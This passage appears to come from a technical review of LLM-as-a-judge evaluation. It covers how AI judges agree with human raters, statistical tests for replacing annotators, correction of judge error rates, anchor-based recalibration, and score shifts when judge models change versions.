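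Some safety scores were low because models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each missing verdict with a random one, which pulls kappa towards 0 but not below it. GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 therefore means that it disagreed with the human raters more often than expected by chance.

Human disagreement does not explain all of the variation between tasks either. People agreed reasonably well with each other about the replies in topical conversations, but GPT-4o did not agree well with them. Small changes to a task can also reduce agreement. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58 on a harder version of the instruction-following test, in which the wrong answers were written to look appealing.

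On tasks with graded scores, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different data sets, so the gap may come from the tasks. The models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about text from other models. This is a problem for anyone who uses a judge to evaluate AI systems, although the tasks differed here too.

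### Physicians, biologists and untrained graders

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on conversations about health. GPT-4.1 grades each reply against written criteria, which might include whether the reply tells someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. To compare this grader with physicians, OpenAI published 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had also judged whether a reply met a criterion.

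The comparison uses macro F1, the average of a grader's F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". The F1 score for each label combines the share of the grader's uses of that label that were right with the share of the true cases it found. Because both labels count equally, a grader that marks everything as "met" scores badly.

*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, reports a macro F1 of only 0.672 when one physician is scored against the others. The paper's grader, Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.698. A grader can therefore match physicians slightly better than they match each other and still disagree with them often.

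A good score on this measure also doesn't show how generous a grader is. GPT-4.1 gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 53.0% on the full HealthBench and 22.8% on its hardest questions. Gemma-4-31B gave the same model 6.9 points more on the full test and 11.6 points more on the hardest questions, where the increase amounts to about half of GPT-4.1's score. The two graders probably marked different runs of the model, which could explain part of the difference. *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

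*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compares scores from five closed models with experts' scores on four tasks. It measures error as the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale's range. Being half a point out on a scale from 1 to 6 is an error of 10%. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 with a plain rubric.

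| Task | GPT-4.1's average error | Non-experts' average error |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by school pupils | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Answers to specialist biology questions | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Attempts by AI agents to order DNA online | 3.8% | – |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | – |

The non-experts were three administrative assistants, who graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants, who graded 48 biology answers and had taken at most an introductory college course in the subject. GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the experts' scores than the non-experts' were, so it is a plausible substitute for untrained graders. The study did not test whether it could replace an expert.

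The biology result is also uncertain. In a simple comparison, GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 points lower than the non-experts'. When Dev and colleagues controlled for individual graders, the difference shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. But every grader is either a person or a machine, so this control probably reduces the comparison to GPT-4.1 against one of the three people.

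Average error can also make a useless judge look acceptable. In one experiment, a program rewrote the prompts to improve them. Four of the five models then had exactly the same error on the DNA task, 18.8%, which suggests that they gave every attempt the same score. With an ordinary prompt, the small model GPT-4.1 nano had an error of 12.9%, so a judge that could not tell a success from a failure would have looked only about six points worse.

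In the RAND report, plain prompts usually worked best. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6% after a language model rewrote the rubric in more detail. A good result with one prompt therefore doesn't show that the same judge will work with another.

### The grading scale

The choice of scale also affects agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range. Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one side is consistently harsher.

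Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The ranking of the scales changed from one benchmark to another, and with only 25 items from each benchmark, some of the differences are probably noise. Agreement varied much more by task. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for how similar two sentences are in meaning, 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench answers.

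The MT-Bench result also shows that average error can mislead. The models' scores differed from the students' by less on MT-Bench (8.5% of the scale) than on sentence similarity (10.2%), even though agreement was far lower on MT-Bench. This happens when most answers get similar scores, because a judge can then stay close to the human average without recognising which answers are better.

Li and colleagues recommend checking the scale for each task. Their results mean that a change of scale between two studies can by itself alter the scores, particularly on subjective tasks. Even after conversion to a common range, the models' scores for the same answer sometimes differed between scales.

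### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or a no to the question of whether a judge can replace human raters. It requires at least three people to label the same random sample of items, typically 50 to 100. For tasks with fixed labels, it works as follows:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the other people whose label the judge matches, and the share whose label the absent person matches.
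2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. As shares of all items, these are ρ_judge and ρ_person.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, to reflect how much cheaper the judge is, and test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. If so, the judge wins against that person.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

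Suppose three doctors each label 100 answers. With the first doctor set aside, the judge matches the other two better than she does on 15 answers, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. The judge is 0.05 behind, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.059. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is

t = (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.059 ≈ −2.5

which is low enough for the judge to win, even after the correction for three tests. With an allowance of 0.1, t is only about −0.8 and the judge does not win. The labels are the same in both cases, and in both the doctor did slightly better than the judge.

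Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money, but this makes the test most lenient for expert work, where mistakes may do the most harm. They say that researchers can choose another value if they justify it, and that the consequences of mistakes are one reason to do so. In their experiments, nearly every judge passed on nearly every data set when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every judge failed when it was below 0.05.

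They tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. On each of eight data sets, at least one closed model passed, but no single model passed on more than six. On photographs of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six human raters and GPT-4o won against none. The lesion results also depended on the property being rated. All the models that could process images passed on colour, such as the number of colours in a lesion, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench, where the raters were three experts.

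Failing the test does not prove that a judge is worse than people, because the sample may be too small to provide enough evidence. A judge can also pass by giving mostly top scores when people do the same. People who rated summaries for factual consistency gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small open-weight model, also gave mostly top scores and was the only model to pass on that property, while stronger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues note that their test detects this match between the two sets of scores, which correlation misses. But a judge that gave every summary the top score would do well for the same reason and would catch no errors. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

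### The human-likeness test

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues test judges on a narrower task. The judge gets a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and grades the chatbot's answer as right, partly right or wrong. The reference answer makes this easier than most judging.

The test has two steps. First, the judge's scores must have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three people's scores. This removes judges that cannot tell good answers from bad ones, but lets through judges that are consistently too harsh. The second step is meant to catch these, using the kappa comparison described earlier:

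z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here κ_judge is the judge's average kappa with the three people, and μ_human and σ_human are the average and standard deviation of the human-human kappas. A judge counts as human-like if its z is between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if its z is above 1, since it then agrees with people more than they usually agree with each other. Han and colleagues accept both kinds of judge, but acknowledge that super-consistency could come from better judgement or from ignoring legitimate differences of opinion.

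Of the 54 models they tested, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both. Five of the 11 closed models passed: GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 chat model failed, with kappas of 0.728 and 0.720.

However, the published z-scores do not match the formula. GPT-4.1's kappa is 0.792, below the human average of 0.801, so its z should be negative, but the paper lists it as 0.41. The listed scores seem to use a human average of about 0.78. With 0.801, several models near the bottom of the list of 27 would fail, so the kappas are more informative than the pass list.

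Unlike the human-likeness test, the alternative annotator test also accounts for chance in the choice of items. This difference matters little with 1,994 answers, but a team that used the human-likeness test with 50 answers could easily pass or fail a judge by luck.

### How combining people's ratings can flatter a judge

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted judges agree with people on subjective tasks at least as well as people agree with each other. One of the studies it lists is JUDGE-BENCH, where most scores were clearly below the level of agreement between people.

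Researchers often combine several people's ratings of an item into one label, such as the median. They then compare the judge's agreement with this label to the agreement between individual people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found that this comparison favours the judge.

Suppose three people rate a summary 3, 4 and 5, so the median is 4. A judge that also rates it 4 matches the combined label exactly, while the people differ from each other by one or two points. Combining the ratings cancels out some individual slips and quirks, so the judge is compared with a more stable label than the people are. To make the comparison fair, each person should also be measured against a combined label made from everyone else's ratings.

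He and colleagues did this for three programming tasks, in which people rated short summaries of code, commit messages (the notes in which programmers explain a change to a program), and the readability of code. For each task, the researchers used the judge that had done best in earlier research. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

| What people rated | Judge | Judge against the combined label | People against each other | One person against the others' combined label |
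|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a change was made (commit messages) | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| What changed (commit messages) | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Readability of code | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Content of summaries (Java code) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

In the first and third rows, the judge appears to beat people under the usual comparison but does worse than them under the fair one. The shortfall on readability could be due to chance, since nine students rated only 124 pieces of code and disagreed a lot.

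A single figure also doesn't show how much people disagree about particular items. All six raters gave the same score for only 8.5% of commit messages when rating what had changed, and 21% when rating why. For roughly half of the messages, their scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

AI judges appear strongest relative to people on the items that people disagree about most. For the content of the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with people's combined label, while agreement between people was close to 0. GPT-4-turbo still led when each person was compared with the others' combined label.

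But choosing items because people disagree about them creates such a lead. On the days when two thermometers differ most, a third thermometer of the same quality will usually be closer to their average than they are to each other. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two people disagreed. The person's lead was larger than GPT-4-turbo's on the same summaries, at 0.48 against 0.26 for Java code and 0.39 against 0.30 for Python, so such a lead does not show that a model is "superhuman".

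Items that everyone agrees about are a better test because the judge has a clear verdict to reproduce. On summaries that all three people scored the same for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python. The three people agree perfectly on these summaries because the summaries were selected that way, so a fair comparison again needs a person whose scores weren't used in the selection. The study ran this check for commit messages. The extra person's alpha was 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why, and GPT-4's was still significantly lower.

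Newer closed models were not consistently better judges. When judging why a change was made, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored 0.60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64, all below the 0.75 of the much older GPT-4. None of the three newer models beat the original judge in more than four of nine comparisons.

This does not show that judges have stopped improving, because He and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked best for the older judges. The older judges had also been the best of several on the same data, which gives them an advantage. Alpha also falls when a judge scores more harshly than the human raters, so a newer model might rank the messages well and still have a low alpha. But a team that replaced GPT-4 with a newer model and kept the old prompt would have the same problem.

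He et al. recommend that people keep reviewing disputed items. To find those items, a team needs ratings from several people, at least for a sample.

### What a judge's errors do to a score

A judge can agree with people on most items and still give a badly wrong score if it makes one kind of mistake much more often than the other. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models.

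Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Raw agreement can be high despite this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on 90.7% of items.

The judge overstates a system's score by more when the system makes more mistakes. Suppose a system gets 700 out of 1,000 answers right. The judge accepts 96% of the 700 correct answers, which is 672. It catches only 25% of the 300 wrong ones and accepts the other 225. The system's reported score is therefore 897 out of 1,000, or 89.7%, but its true score is 70%.

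If both rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true score. Let g be the true share of correct answers, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and n the share of wrong answers that it catches. The share that the judge accepts, p, is made up of correct answers it accepted and wrong answers it missed:

p = g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − n)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with g gives

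p = (1 − n) + g × (t + n − 1)

and solving for g gives

g = (p + n − 1) / (t + n − 1)

With the numbers above, g = (0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.147 / 0.21 = 0.70.

The judge also shrinks differences between systems to 0.21 times their true size, which is the 0.21 in the denominator. If a new version raises the true score from 70% to 80%, the reported score rises by only 2.1 points, from 89.7% to 91.8%, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

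Judges that catch more errors can distort scores in a different way, by rejecting valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of the 14 judges, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. At those rates, a system that is right 70% of the time would score 72.6%, which is close because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, but a system that is right 90% of the time would score only 80.1%.

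The correction works only under certain conditions:

- The judge must do better than chance, so that t + n is greater than 1. If t + n equals 1, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and its verdicts contain no information about g.
- Someone must estimate t and n from items that people have labelled, and those labels must be right.
- The rates must be the same for the system under test as for the labelled items.

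Estimating n is usually the hardest part, because it requires plenty of wrong answers. At the Singapore study's rate of 7.5%, people would have to label about 1,300 items to find 100 wrong answers, and an estimate from those would have a standard error of about 4 points. In the example, using 20% instead of 25% for n would give a corrected score of 61%, and using 30% would give 76%.

Random error in the reported score also matters, because the correction divides it by 0.21, making it almost five times as large. Even with exactly known rates and 1,000 judged answers, the corrected score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

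The third condition can fail when a system improves, because a better system may make fewer but subtler mistakes, which the judge catches less often. Suppose the true score rises to 80% while n falls from 25% to 15%. The judge then reports 93.8%, and a correction that still uses 25% gives 89.5%, almost ten points too high. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may vary with the difficulty of the problem, the type of error and the system that made the error.

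Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same mistakes. About a quarter of the invalid feedback escaped all 14 judges, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of it. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected raised the share caught to 30.9%, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

Their most accurate method estimated the error rates of all 14 judges and the true scores of all 14 systems together, using human labels for some of the systems to determine the error rates. With labels for five systems, it predicted the score of the sixth to within 1.2 points on average. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the verdicts look much the same whether the judges are generous or the systems are good.

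The 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six systems had true scores between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each system's score as the average of the other five, without a judge, would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average. The method has not yet been shown to work for systems that differ more widely.

With a closed judge, the rates also have to stay the same over time. If the provider changes the model, t and n may change too, and users need new verdicts on the labelled items before correcting more scores.

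## Experiments that replace one judge or version with another

When a chatbot's score falls, the chatbot may have got worse or its judge may have become harsher. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the judge. In such experiments, judges that correlate equally well with human scores can differ greatly in how harshly they grade, and a new judge sometimes changes which answers score highest.

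### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 school essays, three times each. Nine were closed models from Anthropic and Amazon, and three were open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, ENEM, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were in English. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, but the plan was made public only after data collection.

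Judges that correlate about equally well with human scores can still give very different scores. On the Portuguese essays, every judge's correlation with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average, Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than people did and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a difference of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Claude's correlation was slightly higher than Llama's, at 0.53 against 0.50.

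Trained people differ much less than AI judges do. Two people scored each English essay, and their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and the harshest of the 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Scores from 11 judges will usually have a wider range than scores from two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the AI judges' averages still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

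Amazon's Nova Lite scored the Portuguese essays 148 points lower than people did on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under Nova Lite's.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a weak reference because they come from websites that correct practice essays, and the data set does not record who the raters were. It is therefore uncertain whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too harsh, but the 219-point difference does not depend on the human scores. Noise in the human scores also lowers every judge's correlation with them.

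All the judges ran on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, with too little output space to reason before scoring. The wording of the rubric also affected how the judges ranked by severity, at least in English. Sunkavalli compared the rankings under two wordings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English, where about 22% of the pairs of judges swapped places.

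Both sets of essays are public, so the models might have seen them in training. To check, Sunkavalli gave 11 of the judges the first 150 words of essays from each set, asked them to continue, and compared the results with the real text. Newly generated essays, which no judge could have seen, served as a control. No judge reproduced the real essays suspiciously well. Sunkavalli acknowledges that this is only weak evidence that the judges hadn't seen the essays, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

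### Correcting an offset with anchors

The usual remedy for a difference in severity is an anchor set of items that people have already scored. The judge scores the same items, and the average difference shows how far to move its scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends doing this for every new judge and also matching the spread of the scores:

s′ = μ_human + (σ_human / σ_judge) × (s − μ_judge)

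Here s is the judge's score, s′ is the corrected score, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the scores on the anchors. Suppose people's scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 180, and the judge's average 450 with a standard deviation of 90. A score of 495 from the judge is half a standard deviation above its average, so it becomes 690, which is half a standard deviation above the human average.

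Sunkavalli tested several corrections on essays outside the anchor set. Without correction, the judges' root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 191 points. Subtracting a constant offset reduced it to 167 with ten anchors and 160 with 100. Also correcting the spread of the scores reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because the judges and people disagreed about individual essays, and shifting or rescaling all the scores together does not change their order.

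The same limit appears at the pass mark. With 100 anchors, the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so the corrected judge still misclassified 26% of the essays.

More complicated corrections need more anchors because there is more to estimate. For a constant offset, which is a single number, Sunkavalli got most of the improvement from ten essays that he got from 100. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) estimated a slope as well as an offset and found no reliable improvement with fewer than about 40 anchors. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a straight-line correction did at least as well as a flexible curve when both used 100 anchors, but the curve did better with 1,500.

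A constant offset can also be wrong for part of the scale. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays an average of 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this difference comes from human error, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a person underrated. For the English essays, Sunkavalli removed this effect by using one person's scores to sort the essays and the other's to check the judges. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

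A correction doesn't carry over to another task either. Some judges' severity relative to the human scores changed by as much as 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. On the same Portuguese essays, one judge's severity changed by 0.79 standard deviations when a single overall score replaced the five criteria. The anchors therefore need to come from the task being judged and use its rubric.

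### What a version change does to the scores

The 12 judges included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how the newer model's scores on the Portuguese essays differed from the older model's. The weighted kappa measures agreement with the human scores on each criterion.

| Change | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
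| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions. A school that graded one year's essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with 4.6 would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if the writing had not changed.

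Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same, but kappa changed in four of the five cases, probably because this kappa falls when a judge's average moves away from the human average. The Llama change fits this explanation, since its scores went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below, so the distance hardly changed, and neither did kappa. The correlations rose by at most 0.03, so a team that watched only the correlation would probably have missed all five shifts.

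These upgrades were to models with new names, so they show how much versions differ but not how often a provider changes a model without telling anyone. The names on the platform also didn't guarantee that the model behind them would stay the same, so part of each shift could come from the software that runs the model.

Sunkavalli also lost access to a judge during the study. The provider restricted Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Sunkavalli discovered this when the service refused all 12 test essays, and had no way to replace the missing scores. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only judge that did not go through the contamination check, because the restriction came first.

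### A monitor with 20 essays

To detect a shift in severity, a team can keep a few essays with their old scores and have the current judge score them again. The test compares the average change, d, with its standard error:

t = d / (s / √m)

Here m is the number of essays and s is the standard deviation of the individual changes. With 20 essays, the test detected each of the four larger shifts in at least 86% of simulated trials, but it usually missed the 19-point Opus shift. Even with the smallest s in the study, 47 points, the standard error for 20 essays is 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is hard to distinguish from noise. With 100 essays and the same s, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the test nearly always detected the shift.

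The monitor compares the judge with its own earlier results, so the team needs human scores only for the next step, recalibrating the new version. Recalibrating both versions of Claude Sonnet on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average. A single recalibration was usually within 13 points of the right correction.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Monitoring a live product is harder because the answers change too. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixes human-scored anchors into the stream of new answers. After every fifth new answer, for example, the current judge re-scores one anchor drawn at random. The anchors and their human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

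Li's method decides when the gap has moved enough by placing imaginary bets. One bet starts with a stake of 1 and gains when the judge scores the anchors lower than it used to. After each anchor, the stake changes as follows:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (q − g))

In this formula, g is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. q is the average of g at the start of monitoring, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, g still averages q, so the stake has no tendency to grow and has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With five rating criteria and two directions there are ten such bets, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after each new result, raised false alarms in 75% of simulated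 streams.

Suppose q is 0.5 and the judge starts scoring 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaling halves the difference, so g falls to 0.425. With the largest allowed bet, λ = 2, the stake grows by 15% per anchor and passes 100 after 33 anchors, or 165 new answers. Real scores vary from anchor to anchor, so detection takes longer.

A second monitor checks for falling scores on the new answers. If it raises an alarm and the anchor monitor does not, the method attributes the alarm to the system. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the second monitor does, the method attributes it to the judge.

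Li tested this on streams of 1,200 stored items, with the change after the first 300:

- When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method detected a changed judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries.
- When the same judge received a stricter prompt, the method blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers, with a waiting period of 300 answers. In half of those runs the system had also got worse. On summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, it was right every time.

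These results used 200 anchors. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, the method detected the Gemini change in only 4 of 60 runs. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, and the method with few anchors wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs. Using too few anchors can be worse than using none if the mistake leads a team to roll back a product that had not gotten worse.

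Li describes the Gemini replacement as a silent version change, but Pro and Flash are different model tiers, so the replacement may not resemble a silent update. The new judge was also more lenient, and the second monitor checks only for falling scores, so it was unlikely to attribute the change to the system. Even with 200 anchors, detection on chatbot answers typically took about 500 items. When both the judge and the system have changed, the method reports only the judge's change.

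Fixed anchors cannot detect every loss of agreement. In *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), the judge stays the same but the conversations change, for instance because users behave differently. The judge may handle the new conversations badly while still scoring the old anchors as before. Revising the prompt with recent human ratings can restore agreement, but Kleinkop and colleagues found no revision method or schedule that worked best everywhere.

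### Why recalibration cannot undo a reordering

A new judge may also rank the answers differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a judge's score for an item as

s = g(w·z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w is a list of weights. The product w·z multiplies each assessment by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b raises or lowers the total, and g turns the total into a score, with higher totals getting higher scores. A new version can fail to match the old one in three ways:

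- **Moved origin:** b changes. Scores rise or fall, but the items stay in the same order.
- **Changed order:** the balance of the weights in w changes, so some items overtake others.
- **Lost resolution:** g becomes almost flat, so good and bad items get nearly the same score.

Recalibration converts each old score into a new one, so it can correct a shift in the scale's zero point. It cannot correct a change in ranking, because the old score does not contain enough information. For example, if the old judge's score is 0.7 times soundness plus 0.3 times novelty, and the new judge reverses the weights, two items with the same old score can get different new scores.

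| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

A and B have the same old score, so any conversion of old scores to new ones would give them the same new score, but the new judge scores them two points apart. C was ahead of A and is now behind it. A conversion that turned high scores into low ones would put A ahead of C, but it would also put B ahead of C, and both judges score C above B. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones and the items are varied enough, some pairs swap order and others do not. No rising or falling conversion can then match the new judge, so the items must be scored again.

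### Three upgrades with frozen weights

Zhang and Yang tested open-weight judges, so that no unannounced change by a provider could explain a difference between two versions. They used 348 research proposals from submissions to machine-learning conferences, 48 of them as anchors, and kept the prompt and settings the same.

Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, on the anchors and on a larger set of 220 proposals. Zhang and Yang classify this as mainly a uniform shift in scores, but the ranking of the proposals also changed somewhat. If a programme selected the top 30% of proposals, switching versions would change 37% of its selection. Running the same version twice changed 24% to 29% of the selection, so the upgrade itself accounts for only about 12 points.

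The change from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was far more damaging. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed, compared with about 70% for a random selection. The exact 59% figure means little, because most of the selection depends on how a program breaks ties, and another analysis in the paper implies a change of about 34%. A team that looked only at the average score would have concluded that the new judge was more lenient.

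Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, and it listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when turning this assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, and they did not collapse on a set of programming tasks. Reading a few of its explanations would not have revealed the problem, and testing it on another task could also have missed it.

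The order of the proposals changed most clearly when Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3. Kendall's tau between the two versions' rankings was 0.51, compared with 0.70 between two runs of Gemma 3 and 0.82 between two runs of Gemma 4. Gemma 4 was also 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as evidence of reordering, but it is weaker evidence than the rankings, because a judge that only spread its scores more widely would produce it too.

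Gemma 4's ranking was also closer to the reviewers' soundness ratings than any other judge's in the experiment, so a new judge that changes the ranking can improve it. Scores from the old and new judges still do not belong in the same table.

The anchors were misleading for Gemma because Gemma 3 had scored them all between 6 and 8, too narrow a range for estimating a slope. The fitted correction multiplied old scores by 2.5 and subtracted 11.67, which turns a 4 into −1.7. On the other proposals, the correction increased the average gap between the versions from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

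A newer model might score differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by less than 0.15 standard deviations, and a list of irrelevant facts had a similar effect. The relevant lists included few of the flaws that reviewers had found, so better evidence might have narrowed the gap more.

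The formula assumes that both versions assess each criterion in the same way and differ only in how they combine the results. This often seems untrue. When another model compared the written reasons for proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point, it found substantially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral.

### Upgrades to hosted models

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before anyone relies on a new judge. It uses anchors that include known good and flawed items, and asks three questions in order:

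1. Do more than half the scores have the same value, or does the judge barely separate good items from flawed ones? If so, do not use it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings differ more than two runs of either version do? If so, score everything again or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree about more than 10% of the items at the pass mark? If so, recalibrate.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of the open-weight results, then applied them unchanged to two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the 220 other proposals. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash, so the newer or stronger model is not always stricter. Neither pair showed a loss of resolution, and Zhang and Yang concluded that both needed recalibration.

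For the GPT pair, they checked this advice on the 220 proposals. The two versions disagreed on whether a proposal deserved at least a 6 in 33% of cases, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. But the versions also ranked the proposals differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between them, compared with 0.82 between two runs of GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the versions also differed more from each other than each did between its own runs. By the second question in the test, the right advice was to score everything again or keep GPT-5.4, but a user can keep a closed judge only as long as its provider offers it.

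Some upgrades make little measurable difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, through its interface. In pairwise comparisons, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the nine tests found a significant difference. By contrast, swapping the order of the two answers changed 14.7% of M2.7's verdicts on one data set.

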